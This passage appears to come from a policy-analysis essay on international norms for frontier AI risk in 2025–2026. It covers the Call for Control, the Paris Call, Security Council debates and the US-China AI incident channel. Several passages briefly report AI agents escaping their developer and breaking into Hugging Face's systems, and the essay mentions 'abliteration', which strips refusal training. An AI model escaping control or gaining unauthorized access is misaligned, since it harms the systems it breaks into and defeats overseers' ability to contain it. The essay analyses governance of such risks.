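The leaders called for mandatory testing, going further than governments had at Bletchley or in Seoul, although they did not use the word "catastrophic". They addressed this demand to companies, but a company cannot make testing compulsory for its competitors. The leaders did not ask governments to pass laws that would make it compulsory for all companies.

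The third demand revived two ideas: capability thresholds, on which the Seoul ministers had failed to produce proposals, and an international institution, which Guterres had raised in the Security Council in 2023. Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The agency's inspectors visit nuclear sites under agreements with states, so real verification of AI would also need binding agreements. The leaders asked United Nations members only to "explore" the idea. As Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out, the call creates no agency or testing regime and specifies no thresholds.

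Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries endorsed the call at its launch, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). The 22 include both the president and the prime minister of Finland, and Ursula von der Leyen for the European Commission. Ten of the 20 countries had taken part at Bletchley: Australia, Canada, Germany, Ireland, Kenya, the Netherlands, Singapore, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The other ten, including South Africa, Kazakhstan and Moldova, had not. Their endorsements brought the norm new supporters, which the Paris statement of 2025 had not done, because the call's text included the danger, the duty to manage it and joint action.

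The call was, however, far from a tipping point by Finnemore and Sikkink's tests. Twenty countries are about a tenth of the United Nations' members. The first list did not include the United States, China, Britain or France, though other leaders could still join. On 22 September President Trump told the General Assembly that his country rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

Even the endorsers varied in their enthusiasm. Karadeglija (2026) reports in *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* that when reporters asked whether Canada was taking a leading role abroad, its AI minister, Evan Solomon, pointed to domestic legislation, including planned rules for chatbots. He also mentioned $150 million for Bengio's work on safer AI, which is more than most governments have spent on the subject.

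Civil rights campaigners objected that the call would waste time. Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin group, argued that societies were losing control of the companies, not the technology, and that a global agreement would take years to negotiate. cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* reports his view that the European Union and the United States should instead enforce existing laws, including those against hacking, and threaten executives with prison and companies with fines in the billions.

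Spielkamp is right that the call contains no penalties, and hacking laws seem to fit the summer's incidents. They fit the other dangers less well, since a model can help someone design a pathogen without breaking into any computer system. His alternative also depends on two governments, one of which had just refused international control. A country such as Kenya, with no leading developer to prosecute, can do more by pressing for common rules.

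### The Security Council and the scientific panel

On 23 September, France used its presidency of the Security Council to convene a ministerial briefing on frontier AI. The council had already discussed AI in 2023, but according to the Center on International Cooperation, this was its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, including loss of control. France argued that the subject belonged before the council because AI makes expertise in cyberattacks, biology and chemistry easier to obtain, for harmful as well as peaceful purposes.

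Four people from outside government briefed the council, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Bengio named three threats: catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control. Sam Altman of OpenAI said companies should not build systems unless they have strong evidence that they can keep them safe. Amodei proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted ways for states to verify one another's commitments, and common tests for misuse and loss of control.

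The fourth speaker, Clément Delangue, led Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents had attacked, but he was the least willing to talk about catastrophe. He warned against science-fiction imagery and decisions based on fear, and thought the greatest danger was that only a few companies and countries would have powerful AI. He wanted companies to share full records of what their agents do, and favoured wider use of open models.

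Despite their differences, all four asked for common international arrangements for reporting or disclosing AI incidents. This is probably the easiest part of the norm for governments to accept, because they can report an incident without first agreeing how much risk is tolerable. But incident reports come after something has gone wrong, so they can't replace tests before release.

Ministers stressed states' duty to manage catastrophic AI risks more than governments had in 2023. The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said that protecting the public could not be left to technology companies, and his French counterpart, Jean-Noël Barrot, called for an international framework, according to Hürriyet Daily News (2026). The United States opposed a global regulator, while China favoured stronger regulation and cross-border cooperation.

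The council could also draw on a new scientific source, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which Bengio co-chairs and which governments had supported in the Paris statement of 2025. As the General Assembly opened, the panel published a brief on AI safety and the risks of losing human control, with a detailed account of the Hugging Face attack. Guterres welcomed both the brief and the Call for Control, and urged experts from the leading laboratories and safety institutes to engage with the panel (WAM, 2026).

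The choice in Paris of a United Nations panel on AI in general had seemed to dilute Bletchley's research network on frontier risks. Yet the panel has taken up the hardest of those risks, while the United States no longer supports Bengio's other report. The panel's brief is evidence of what scientists think, but it does not mean that governments have accepted the findings. The attention AI received in the General Assembly that month also reveals little about governments' views. Speakers mentioned it in 128 of 194 speeches, up from five speeches four years earlier, but they were concerned with fair access as well as control.

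### From Evian to Paris

France was pursuing a third route at the same time through the G7, whose presidency it held in 2026. On 17 June, G7 leaders had met the heads of AI companies at the group's summit in Évian. France then proposed a high-level G7 group to test advanced models and share information about risks and incidents. The French digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, told the Senate in Paris that she had sought support for it at two ministerial meetings, in September and October. UA.News' *US rejects France's G7 advanced AI safety initiative* (2026), citing Politico Europe, reports that the United States would not join the other six members in a statement and asked them to wait for its own assessment. An unnamed White House official called the plan vague and feared unnecessary bureaucracy.

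On 20 October France published a summary in its own name, which mentioned the possibility of such a group but did not bind the other members. Le Hénanff intended to try again in December. Meanwhile, President Macron turned to a looser gathering, where no single government could block a text.

Macron brought together about 50 people, most of them by video, on 9 November, the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), they included the leaders of eight other countries, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and representatives of the United Nations and the OECD. dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP/KI-Risiken* reported that no official representative of the European Union was on the list of participants, although the EU makes many of the rules that apply to AI in France.

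Macron said that AI posed "real risks to our collective security". Less than two years earlier, he had hosted a summit whose final statement left out catastrophic harm. He still wanted investment in AI, so the change was most likely due to the summer's incidents and the companies' own warnings.

### The three commitments of the Paris Call

The meeting ended with the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), which the Dutch government published as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026). Governments and companies, which had agreed to separate documents at the summits, both signed this one. It contains some promises for all signatories and others specific to each group.

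First, policymakers, researchers and developers will establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They will pay particular attention to dangerous misuse, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and to "risks arising from growing autonomy or model misalignment, including loss of control". A misaligned model pursues something other than what its developers intended. The signatories will publish their non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format and collect them in a public repository. They expect the network of safety institutes, which Britain coordinates, to help make results comparable.

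This wording restores both dangers that governments dropped in Paris in 2025. It is also more precise about loss of control than the Bletchley Declaration, since it names two possible causes. The word "catastrophic" is again missing. The signatories refer instead to "systemic risks", "serious harm" and "large-scale damages", which cover catastrophes but also lesser events, such as a long failure of a payment system.

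In the second commitment, on responsibility, the signatories promise "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognize, under those authorities' oversight and with independent evaluation. This treats governments as supervisors of the developers, and describes the state's role more clearly than any earlier text in this history. But the signatories do not promise to adopt any standards, so the commitment requires nothing in a country that has none. Finland, France and the Netherlands already have some through the EU's AI Act.

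Policymakers also recognized that their laws should clarify who is liable for large-scale damage, including damage across borders. Developers made more definite promises:

- They will disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks.
- They will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk".
- They will build in mechanisms to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use.
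- They will work on clear internal governance, with independent oversight.

The promise on shutdown mechanisms responds to the events of July, when agents escaped before their developer had released anything. It requires companies to have such a mechanism but sets no conditions for using it. In Seoul, companies had promised not to develop a model at all if they could not keep its risks below a threshold. The Paris Call contains no thresholds for companies or governments. Developers also acknowledged the risk of "abliteration", a technique that removes a model's trained tendency to refuse harmful requests. They promised no remedy because they also wanted to preserve the benefits of open models.

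Third, the signatories committed to information sharing, incident reporting and early warning. They recognized the value of a common classification of incidents and of prompt reports on "serious cyber and AI control incidents". Governments will offer employees and others confidential channels to report systemic risks without retaliation. The text is weaker than the Call for Control on joint institutions, because the signatories agreed only to explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help.

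The signatories cited as groundwork the G7's Hiroshima process of 2023, the companies' Seoul commitments, the Evian meeting, the Security Council meeting of 23 September and the Call for Control. They did not mention the Bletchley Declaration or the governments' Seoul texts on severe risks and thresholds. The choice may reflect who was in the meeting, since companies had been party to the Seoul commitments but not to the declarations. Still, the companies' commitments are the only part of the Bletchley and Seoul record that the text mentions.

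### Who signed and who did not

Official accounts differ on who signed. The Government of the Netherlands lists nine governments, including the United Kingdom, and nine companies. The Canadian prime minister's office lists six governments, ten companies and four civil society organizations, according to Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026). The French presidency named the same six governments. The table lists all nine governments and their records on the two earlier texts.

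| Government | Signed, by the French and Canadian accounts | At Bletchley | Among the first endorsers of the Call for Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bahrain | Yes | No | Yes |
| Canada | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Finland | Yes | No | Yes |
| France | Yes | Yes | No |
| Netherlands | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Norway | Yes | No | Yes |
| Japan | No | Yes | No |
| Sierra Leone | No | No | No |
| United Kingdom | No | Yes | No |

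The shorter list is more likely to be right. El Balad's *رئيسة وزراء اليابان تدعو إلى تعاون دولي لمواجهة التحديات الأمنية للذكاء الاصطناعي* reports that Japan's chief cabinet secretary, Minoru Kihara, said his government had decided not to sign. The leaders of Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom took part in the meeting, so the Dutch list may have counted participants as signatories. The UK government's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026) describes what the prime minister said at the meeting but does not mention a signature.

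Five of the nine governments on the Dutch list had taken part at Bletchley, as had three of the six on the shorter list (Canada, France and the Netherlands). By either list, most of the governments that had accepted the norm in 2023 did not sign in Paris. Every government on the shorter list except France had already endorsed the Call for Control. Germany, Australia and Singapore had also endorsed that call but are on neither list.

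Japan's refusal to sign is another example of how little a missing signature can show about a state's position. Its prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, told the meeting that loss of control and the use of AI in cyberattacks were new security challenges that required international cooperation, according to Jiji Press' *Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting*. She also wants Japan to host an AI summit soon. Kihara said it was too early to settle on a particular approach. Japan thus publicly accepted the danger and the need for joint action, and disputed only how to apply the duty.

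The absence of the United States and China matters more, because the leading developers are based there. Google and Meta did not sign (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). Neither did Amazon, xAI or any Chinese developer. The ten signatories are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia (the Dutch list omits Sakana). Only five of them had made the Seoul commitments, and one of those, Mistral, missed the deadline for its safety framework.

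### Criticism of the Paris Call

Critics focused on enforcement. The French safety group CeSIA said the Paris Call lacked teeth, according to Stanciuc. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, used the same expression. In Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?*, he said he did not object to the content of the text, but that voluntary standards had failed before and would fail again without regulators to follow them up. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* added that it was unclear how effective the commitments could be without the United States and China.

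The signatories do not seem to have answered the point about enforcement directly. Macron said he had obtained commitments from everyone on evaluation, alerts and developers' responsibility. The French presidency claimed that company commitments to an internationally coordinated response to these risks had been brought together for the first time. That claim is hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, which the text cites. A better defence would be that the Paris Call refers to national authorities with powers of their own, at least in the European Union. The Call could also serve as a draft for binding rules, as the Seoul commitments did for the laws in California and New York.

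The history of those commitments mostly supports the critics. Eight of twenty companies missed the Seoul deadline and faced no official penalty. The Paris Call sets no deadline for its common framework, its repository or its reporting channels, and it names nobody to check progress. It will therefore be harder to tell when a company has failed to keep its promises from November 2026 than it was to count the frameworks due in February 2025.

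### Britain's plans for the G20

Andy Burnham, who became Britain's prime minister in summer 2026, told the General Assembly on 22 September that he would make AI central to Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States and China. He said that elected governments must take the fundamental decisions about frontier AI, and promised to work towards global principles and standards for transparency, access and safe development. ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026) reports that his model is the G20's response to the 2008 financial crisis, when small working groups drew up principles that each country then implemented itself. In the same speech he announced an AI partnership with the United States to protect critical infrastructure.

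Burnham hopes leaders will agree to a "pact" at their summit in Manchester in November 2027. Officials and industry leaders told Politico about the obstacles, and the Greek news site Enikos relayed its analysis. One wanted something close to a coalition of the willing, and another said success would be a huge victory for the middle powers. Few people knew what form the pact would take. Burnham admitted that he had at first needed persuading to give AI its own cabinet minister.

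The comparison with 2008 gives some encouragement that the method could work, but governments had a stronger motive to act then. The financial crisis had already damaged the largest economies when the G20 acted, and the United States wanted help from the other members. AI has done little damage so far, and Washington objects to global governance. Burnham was due to take over the G20 presidency from Trump in Miami in December 2026, and Politico expected him to avoid any major move there and begin with private talks.

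## The United States and China, 2025 to 2026

Most frontier models come from American and Chinese companies, yet neither government signed the Paris Call or was among the first endorsers of the Call for Control. In the same autumn, the two governments agreed to hold talks on AI risks and set up a channel for reporting incidents. An arrangement between these two states could do more to serve the purpose of the frontier risk norm than dozens of signatures from other states. Its value depends on what each government accepts at home and whether both interpret it the same way.

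### American policy after the Paris summit

In July 2025, five months after Vance told the Paris summit to turn from safety to opportunity, the White House published America's AI Action Plan. Most of the plan is about removing regulation, building data centres and exporting American technology. But it also says that the most powerful systems may soon create new national security risks, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It assigns the renamed testing centre to evaluate frontier models for these risks together with developers. It also calls for institutions that receive federal research money to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and customers.

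The administration thus accepted the danger of misuse and gave the government some responsibility for managing it, but did not restore Biden's requirement to report test results. Officials were less concerned about loss of control than about misuse. They recommended research on how models work and how to control them, but mainly because unpredictable models are hard to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake. In the chapter on diplomacy, they complained that international bodies had promoted burdensome rules and vague codes of conduct, and proposed to counter Chinese influence in those bodies.

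Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, made this last argument to the Security Council in September 2025. He said the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control over AI, and wanted to rely on sovereign nations and cooperation between statesmen instead of bureaucratic management. His objection left room for agreements between governments, as long as no international body controlled them.

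Trump was blunter when he spoke to the General Assembly on 22 September 2026, rejecting a "globalist scheme" to control AI. Arab News quotes him as saying that the United States would "encourage it, not rein it in" and would watch it closely "through the Department of Justice". That department enforces existing laws, and the country had no federal law on frontier models. According to *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026), a Xinhua report in Global Times, Trump also spoke of keeping the American lead safely and responsibly.

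A week later, on 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses his new name for AI. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, and that Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding".

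External auditors would go further than the loosely defined outside testing in the White House commitments of 2023, but companies can choose an undemanding auditor if no public authority sets the standard. The accord is also weaker because Biden's officials had presented the 2023 commitments as a bridge to binding law, whereas Trump had spent the month before the signing arguing against guardrails. The accord shows that the administration considered companies' safety practices a matter for the president, but it is poor evidence that the administration accepted a duty to manage the risks itself.

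### China's proposals and its signatures

Xi Jinping launched a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit. In it, China asked developers to keep AI under human control and supported talks at the United Nations on an international institution to govern it. In July 2025, three days after the American plan appeared, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organization at a conference in Shanghai. China still prefers a universal forum. In September 2026 its foreign ministry again said the United Nations should have a central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

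Human control is the most consistent theme in Xi's own statements. At the White House on 24 September 2026, he said that China and the United States had "both the capability and responsibility to develop and manage AI for good" and should keep its development under human control (ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) quotes the speech). Neither leader has described the duty of states more directly. But Xi did not say what counts as losing control, or what a government should do about a company close to that point. In return, he demanded that the two countries stop erecting barriers against each other in AI, apparently referring to American limits on chip exports (Sputnik's *China, US Can Continue Dialogue on AI to Weigh Risks, Benefits* (2026) relays the remarks, which the Chinese foreign ministry released).

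China's signatures follow a different pattern from its speeches. The table sets them beside those of the United States.

| Text | Names severe risks from frontier AI | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Yes | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 2024 | Yes | Joined | Did not join |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | No | Did not sign | Signed |
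| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | No | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Call for Control, September 2026 | Yes | Not among the first endorsers | Not among the first endorsers |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Yes | Did not sign | Did not sign |

Since Bletchley, China has joined only the texts that leave out severe risks. Its objections to the forums may partly explain this. In November 2026, the foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that China opposed "closed, exclusive groupings" in AI, as paraphrased by VOA (2026), the American government's international broadcaster. But such objections don't explain why China didn't join the Call for Control, whose sponsors launched it at the United Nations and raised the idea of an international institution, as China itself had. China may have held back because the text called for mandatory testing before release, but that is a guess.

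### The incident channel

On 20 September 2026 the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in Manhattan. The talks did not cover chip export controls, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Bessent wanted more transparency "between the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers in the world" (Sedensky, 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*). The Chinese commerce ministry said that the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI within their trade consultations (Global Times, 2026, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*). Officials had already met outside those consultations, in Geneva in May 2024, under Biden.

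Trump and Xi approved the plan during Xi's state visit that week. Each government published its own text, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The texts agree on the substance, which is a dialogue on "risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The Americans called it a Super Intelligence Dialogue and expected the next exchange "by" November, while the Chinese called it an AI Dialogue and expected it "in" November. The White House also said the leaders had agreed on Trump's term, but Beijing said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*.

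These differences are trivial. More importantly, both governments put the same undertaking in writing, which they had not done on frontier risks since Bletchley. Yeni Şafak reported Bessent as saying that the talks could cover responses to uncontrollable AI agents and to the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups. Ministers in Seoul had described nearly the same dangers in a text that China did not endorse.

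VOA, citing Reuters, reported that the channel was not yet operational by mid-November and that the two sides still relied largely on direct contact between senior officials. After the leaders met again on 19 November, The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* still described the channel's scope and operation as unclear.

The telephone line is the easy part of setting up an AI incident channel between the United States and China. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, explained in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first need a domestic system requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents to report to each other, and probably assign technical staff to the work. He thought one likely trigger would be an AI agent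 gaining unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the governments to concentrate on incidents that badly hurt people or the economy, such as an AI system accidentally shutting down a hospital. The July attack on Hugging Face involved the kind of unauthorized access Triolo described, but it may not have done enough harm to be the kind of incident Chan had in mind.

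The United States does not meet Triolo's first condition. Its testing center asked developers in October to notify the government of incidents, but the practices it issued are voluntary. The US government could therefore promise to warn China about incidents and still not learn of one because the company involved did not report it.

Another weakness is that the channel grew out of trade talks. Bessent's counterpart is Vice Premier He Lifeng, with whom he also negotiates tariffs, and the trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. If the truce collapses, the AI talks could end too. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former American security official, thought that the September results might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow. He still saw some use in talks that help both governments understand the risks.

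### Two accounts of Shenzhen

Bessent raised expectations for the next meeting in a speech on 10 November, saying the two sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment "firmly in command" (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, alongside a summit of Asian and Pacific economies.

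Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) gives the Chinese account. Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. Xinhua reports no remarks by Trump on AI, and does not mention the incident channel, the exchange of testing methods or any agreement on military AI.

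The American account comes from an interview Bessent gave CNBC the next day. He said the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reported that Bessent counted the agreement among the trip's major achievements. Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*).

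The two accounts are compatible, since a general call for human control would cover military decisions. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement released after the talks includes the military agreement, and *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how it would work. Bessent's two phrases also differ, since one covers any military decision while the other would allow AI to act alone in minor ones. By contrast, when Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, both governments put it in writing.

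Even a firm agreement on military AI would cover only part of the frontier risk norm. It would restrain commanders who want to hand decisions to a machine, but it would not address the risk of a company's model escaping or helping someone make a pathogen. The exchange of testing methods would have fit the norm better because it concerns models before release.

The presidents are expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami, which Cotidianul's *SUA nu îi invită pe șefii FMI și Băncii Mondiale* (2026) dates to 14 and 15 December 2026. According to NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda*, the American hosts have cut the G20's 16 working groups to four tracks and put AI on the agenda as a field for innovation, alongside deregulation and energy. A private meeting between Trump and Xi therefore looks like a better opportunity for progress on the channel than the summit itself.

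### Danger, duty and joint action

China accepts the danger, at least in general terms. It endorsed the Bletchley wording on catastrophic harm, has kept its seat on the panel for Bengio's report, and warns of safety risks at nearly every meeting with Washington. Xi also affirms that states have a duty to manage the danger. There is less evidence that China acts on this duty, since its companies failed to publish their safety frameworks after Seoul. China favors joint action in principle but is selective about taking part. It supports the United Nations and talks with Washington, but has not joined the network of safety institutes or either of the autumn's calls.

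The American position is less clear. One charitable reading is that the United States accepts that states must manage the danger and disputes only the form of cooperation. Kratsios's argument at the Security Council, the weapons tests in the Action Plan and the agreement with China all fit this reading, as do some of Trump's remarks after Shenzhen. Frudd reported that Trump told Fox News he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" and would work on them together. At the summit, Trump had called AI "almost completely good" but with "some bad elements", and added that "we have to be careful".

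In other statements, American officials objected to more than the form of cooperation. Before Xi's visit in September, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and claimed that this was China's position too (Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026)). In Shenzhen he opposed both "globalist regulation" and "anything to control or stifle" the technology, which would rule out strict American laws as well as international ones. He told Fox News that he would not accept rules that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". Kratsios had questioned the danger itself in New Delhi, where he called the risks "speculative".

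Washington does accept some multilateral texts. Four days before the Shenzhen meeting, the State Department announced that the United States and nine partners, including Britain, Japan and India, had signed the San Francisco Declaration on protecting AI supply chains. VOA reports that the signatories will work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive technology. The American government will evidently accept joint commitments that hinder its rivals. But it has so far refused international oversight of its own developers, and it has not set up a binding national system instead.

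Bessent's comments on competition suggest how officials reconcile these positions. He called Chinese models "dangerous" and said the best defence was for American laboratories "to continue at the frontier". On this view, the government manages the danger by keeping American laboratories ahead, so almost anything that slows them makes the country less safe. The argument has some force for cyberattacks, where a defender with the better model may find weaknesses first. It fails for loss of control, because the leading American laboratory built the agents that broke into Hugging Face, and a longer lead would not have stopped them.

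The claim that Washington disputes only the form of cooperation is therefore about half right. Since September 2026 the administration has accepted that governments should watch for dangerous AI, test for some of it and warn each other. It has not accepted that governments should be able to stop a company, and Trump has not named a danger that would change his mind. His talk of "moderate regulations" would be the first real sign that he is changing it if a bill or a joint text with China followed.

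## Reversal, dormancy or shallow acceptance

The table lists the main intergovernmental texts from 2023 to November 2026. "Yes" means a government signed, endorsed or joined the text. The counts leave out the European Union and other organizations, and the percentages are shares of the 193 United Nations members.

| Text | States | US | China | UK | Wording on large-scale harm | Duties on states | Follow-up |
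|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 (14.5%) | Yes | Yes | Yes | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Build risk-based national policies, with no minimum | Scientific report and further summits |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | 27 (14.0%) | Yes | No | Yes | "Severe" risks | Establish frameworks for managing the risks | Proposals on thresholds due in February 2025, never agreed |
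| Paris statement, February 2025 | 58 (30.1%) | No | Yes | No | None | Join a "global reflection" that includes safety | United Nations panel and dialogue on AI in general |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | 90 (46.6%) | Yes | Yes | Yes | None | None beyond voluntary initiatives | Geneva summit in June 2027 |
| Call for Control, September 2026 | 20 at launch (10.4%) | No | No | No | "Serious risks to safety and security" | Coordinate standards, share incident reports, explore an international institution | Open to more endorsers, no date set |
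| US and Chinese texts, September 2026 | 2 (1.0%) | Yes | Yes | Not a party | "Risks and benefits" | Hold a dialogue and open a channel for incidents | Channel not working by mid-November |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | 6 or 9 (3.1% or 4.7%) | No | No | Accounts differ | "Large-scale damages", loss of control | Build a common evaluation framework, protect whistleblowers | Open to more signatories, no deadline |

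### The cascade test in numbers

According to Finnemore and Sikkink, norms rarely tip before a third of states adopt them. For the frontier risk norm, that means 65 of the 193 members of the United Nations. The 28 countries at Bletchley were less than half that number. The New Delhi declaration passed it easily, since even the 86 countries in the first reports are 45 per cent of the membership. But governments that endorsed the declaration accepted nothing about catastrophic risk, so their endorsements do not count towards a cascade of this norm.

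More states endorsed the summit texts as the wording weakened. No text that names a severe danger has the support of more than 28 states, while the two summit texts that omit the danger have 58 and 90. These counts don't show that governments will sign only if a text leaves out catastrophe. Britain invited just 30 countries to Bletchley, and all 28 that came accepted the wording. Most of the countries that later joined in Paris or New Delhi had never been asked to accept anything stronger.

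The Call for Control is a fairer test because any government could have joined at the launch, and Hindustan Times noted that it remained open to further endorsements. Twenty governments joined at the launch, far fewer than in New Delhi, but the leaders also asked for more, including mandatory testing, and there was no summit host for a refusal to embarrass. Undemanding wording probably helped to attract signatures, especially the American one in New Delhi, but these figures cannot show how much.

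A more generous count includes every country that has accepted at least one text naming severe risks from frontier AI. Twenty-eight did so at Bletchley, and Mexico and New Zealand joined them in Seoul. Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026) lists ten more, from Iceland to South Africa, among the first endorsers of the Call for Control. The total is 40 countries, or 21 per cent (41 if Sierra Leone signed the Paris Call). Another 17 members of the European Union accepted none of these texts individually but have binding rules on frontier models under the AI Act. Adding them gives 57, still eight short of 65. That figure includes the United States because of what it accepted under Biden.

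### Whether critical states can make up for numbers

Bletchley looks more successful when judged by which states accepted the norm rather than how many. Its declaration is the only text in the table that both names a severe danger and has the support of the United States and China. Finnemore and Sikkink also allow that a norm may define proper behaviour for only a subset of states, such as liberal or European ones. If the relevant subset is the countries that matter most for advanced AI, acceptance was close to complete in 2023, because all sixteen possible core members identified by Velasco and colleagues took part. Measured this way, the norm started near its maximum support and then lost ground, although it never came near a cascade among all states.

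An agreement between the United States and China could achieve much of the norm's purpose without anyone else, because they control most of the world's AI computing power. But it would be a bargain rather than a norm, because each would keep it only as long as the other did, and a third country could not reproach either for breaking a promise made only to the other. The whaling ban worked with few adherents largely because American law threatened the fisheries of states that kept whaling, and nobody has comparable leverage over the United States or China.

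Conversely, a large group of states could start a cascade without the great powers. Petrova (2019), in *Naming and Praising in Humanitarian Norm Development*, studied the 1997 landmine treaty and the 2008 cluster munitions treaty, which the United States, Russia and China all opposed. She argues that such norms can take off because great powers oppose them, and earlier than the standard account would suggest. Some governments want to lead, and campaigners praise them for it instead of shaming those that lag behind. Finland and Norway may have seen a similar chance to lead in 2026. Such a cascade could bring the count to 65 and make an American refusal more awkward, but Finland's restraint would not make American models safer.

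### The argument for reversal

The case that states reversed the norm rests mainly on the United States:

1. In 2023 the United States accepted in writing that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm and that governments should respond together.
2. A state reverses a norm if it denies the duty, dismantles the practices that carry it out and adopts a contrary rule.
3. From January 2025 the United States did all of this.
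4. The norm cannot achieve its purpose without the United States.
5. Therefore, the American reversal was a reversal of the norm.

The best evidence is how American officials justified the change. At the Paris summit, Vance said that "pro-growth AI policies" should come before safety, the BBC reported. He was defending a contrary priority, not making an excuse. The administration had already revoked the duty to report test results, and it later told its testing centre to resist foreign regulation. The position also outlasted the summit. In September 2026 Kratsios warned the Security Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation.

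Some observers saw a wider reversal at the time. The newsletter article *World Powers Move to Lighten AI Regulation* called the Paris summit "a major shift in global AI policy" and said that "doomsayers have lost influence". The second claim now looks wrong, since the Security Council was discussing loss of control nineteen months later.

American conduct is the most serious difficulty for this argument. Yet the American testing centre signed agreements with more developers, issued guidance on agents that escape control, and kept its seat in the international network, while the White House agreed to exchange warnings with China. A government that had fully reversed the norm would have stopped testing for catastrophic risks. The administration did reverse the American position on binding domestic duties and on multilateral action, including oversight from abroad, but it has not consistently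 denied the danger.

Even if American policy had changed completely, inferring from it that the norm itself had reversed would be the weakest step in the argument. A critical state can defeat a norm's purpose by leaving, but other states may still believe that the duty exists and that the departing state is neglecting it. Macron answered Vance in Paris by defending regulation: "We need these rules for AI to move forward." In 2026 twenty governments asked for the mandatory testing that Washington opposes. Britain is sometimes grouped with the United States because both refused to sign in Paris, but it kept testing for the same dangers and later gave its institute more money. The later texts show no sign that any other Bletchley country adopted the American position.

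### The argument for dormancy

On the dormancy reading, governments put the norm aside for nineteen months, from the Paris statement in February 2025 to the Call for Control in September 2026:

1. A norm lies dormant if states neither invoke nor extend it for a time, do not repudiate it, and can take it up again.
2. In Paris and New Delhi, governments neither invoked the norm nor repudiated it.
3. The safety institutes, the scientific report and the companies' frameworks survived, so governments had something to return to.
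4. In autumn 2026 governments took up the same norm again.
5. Therefore, the norm had been dormant.

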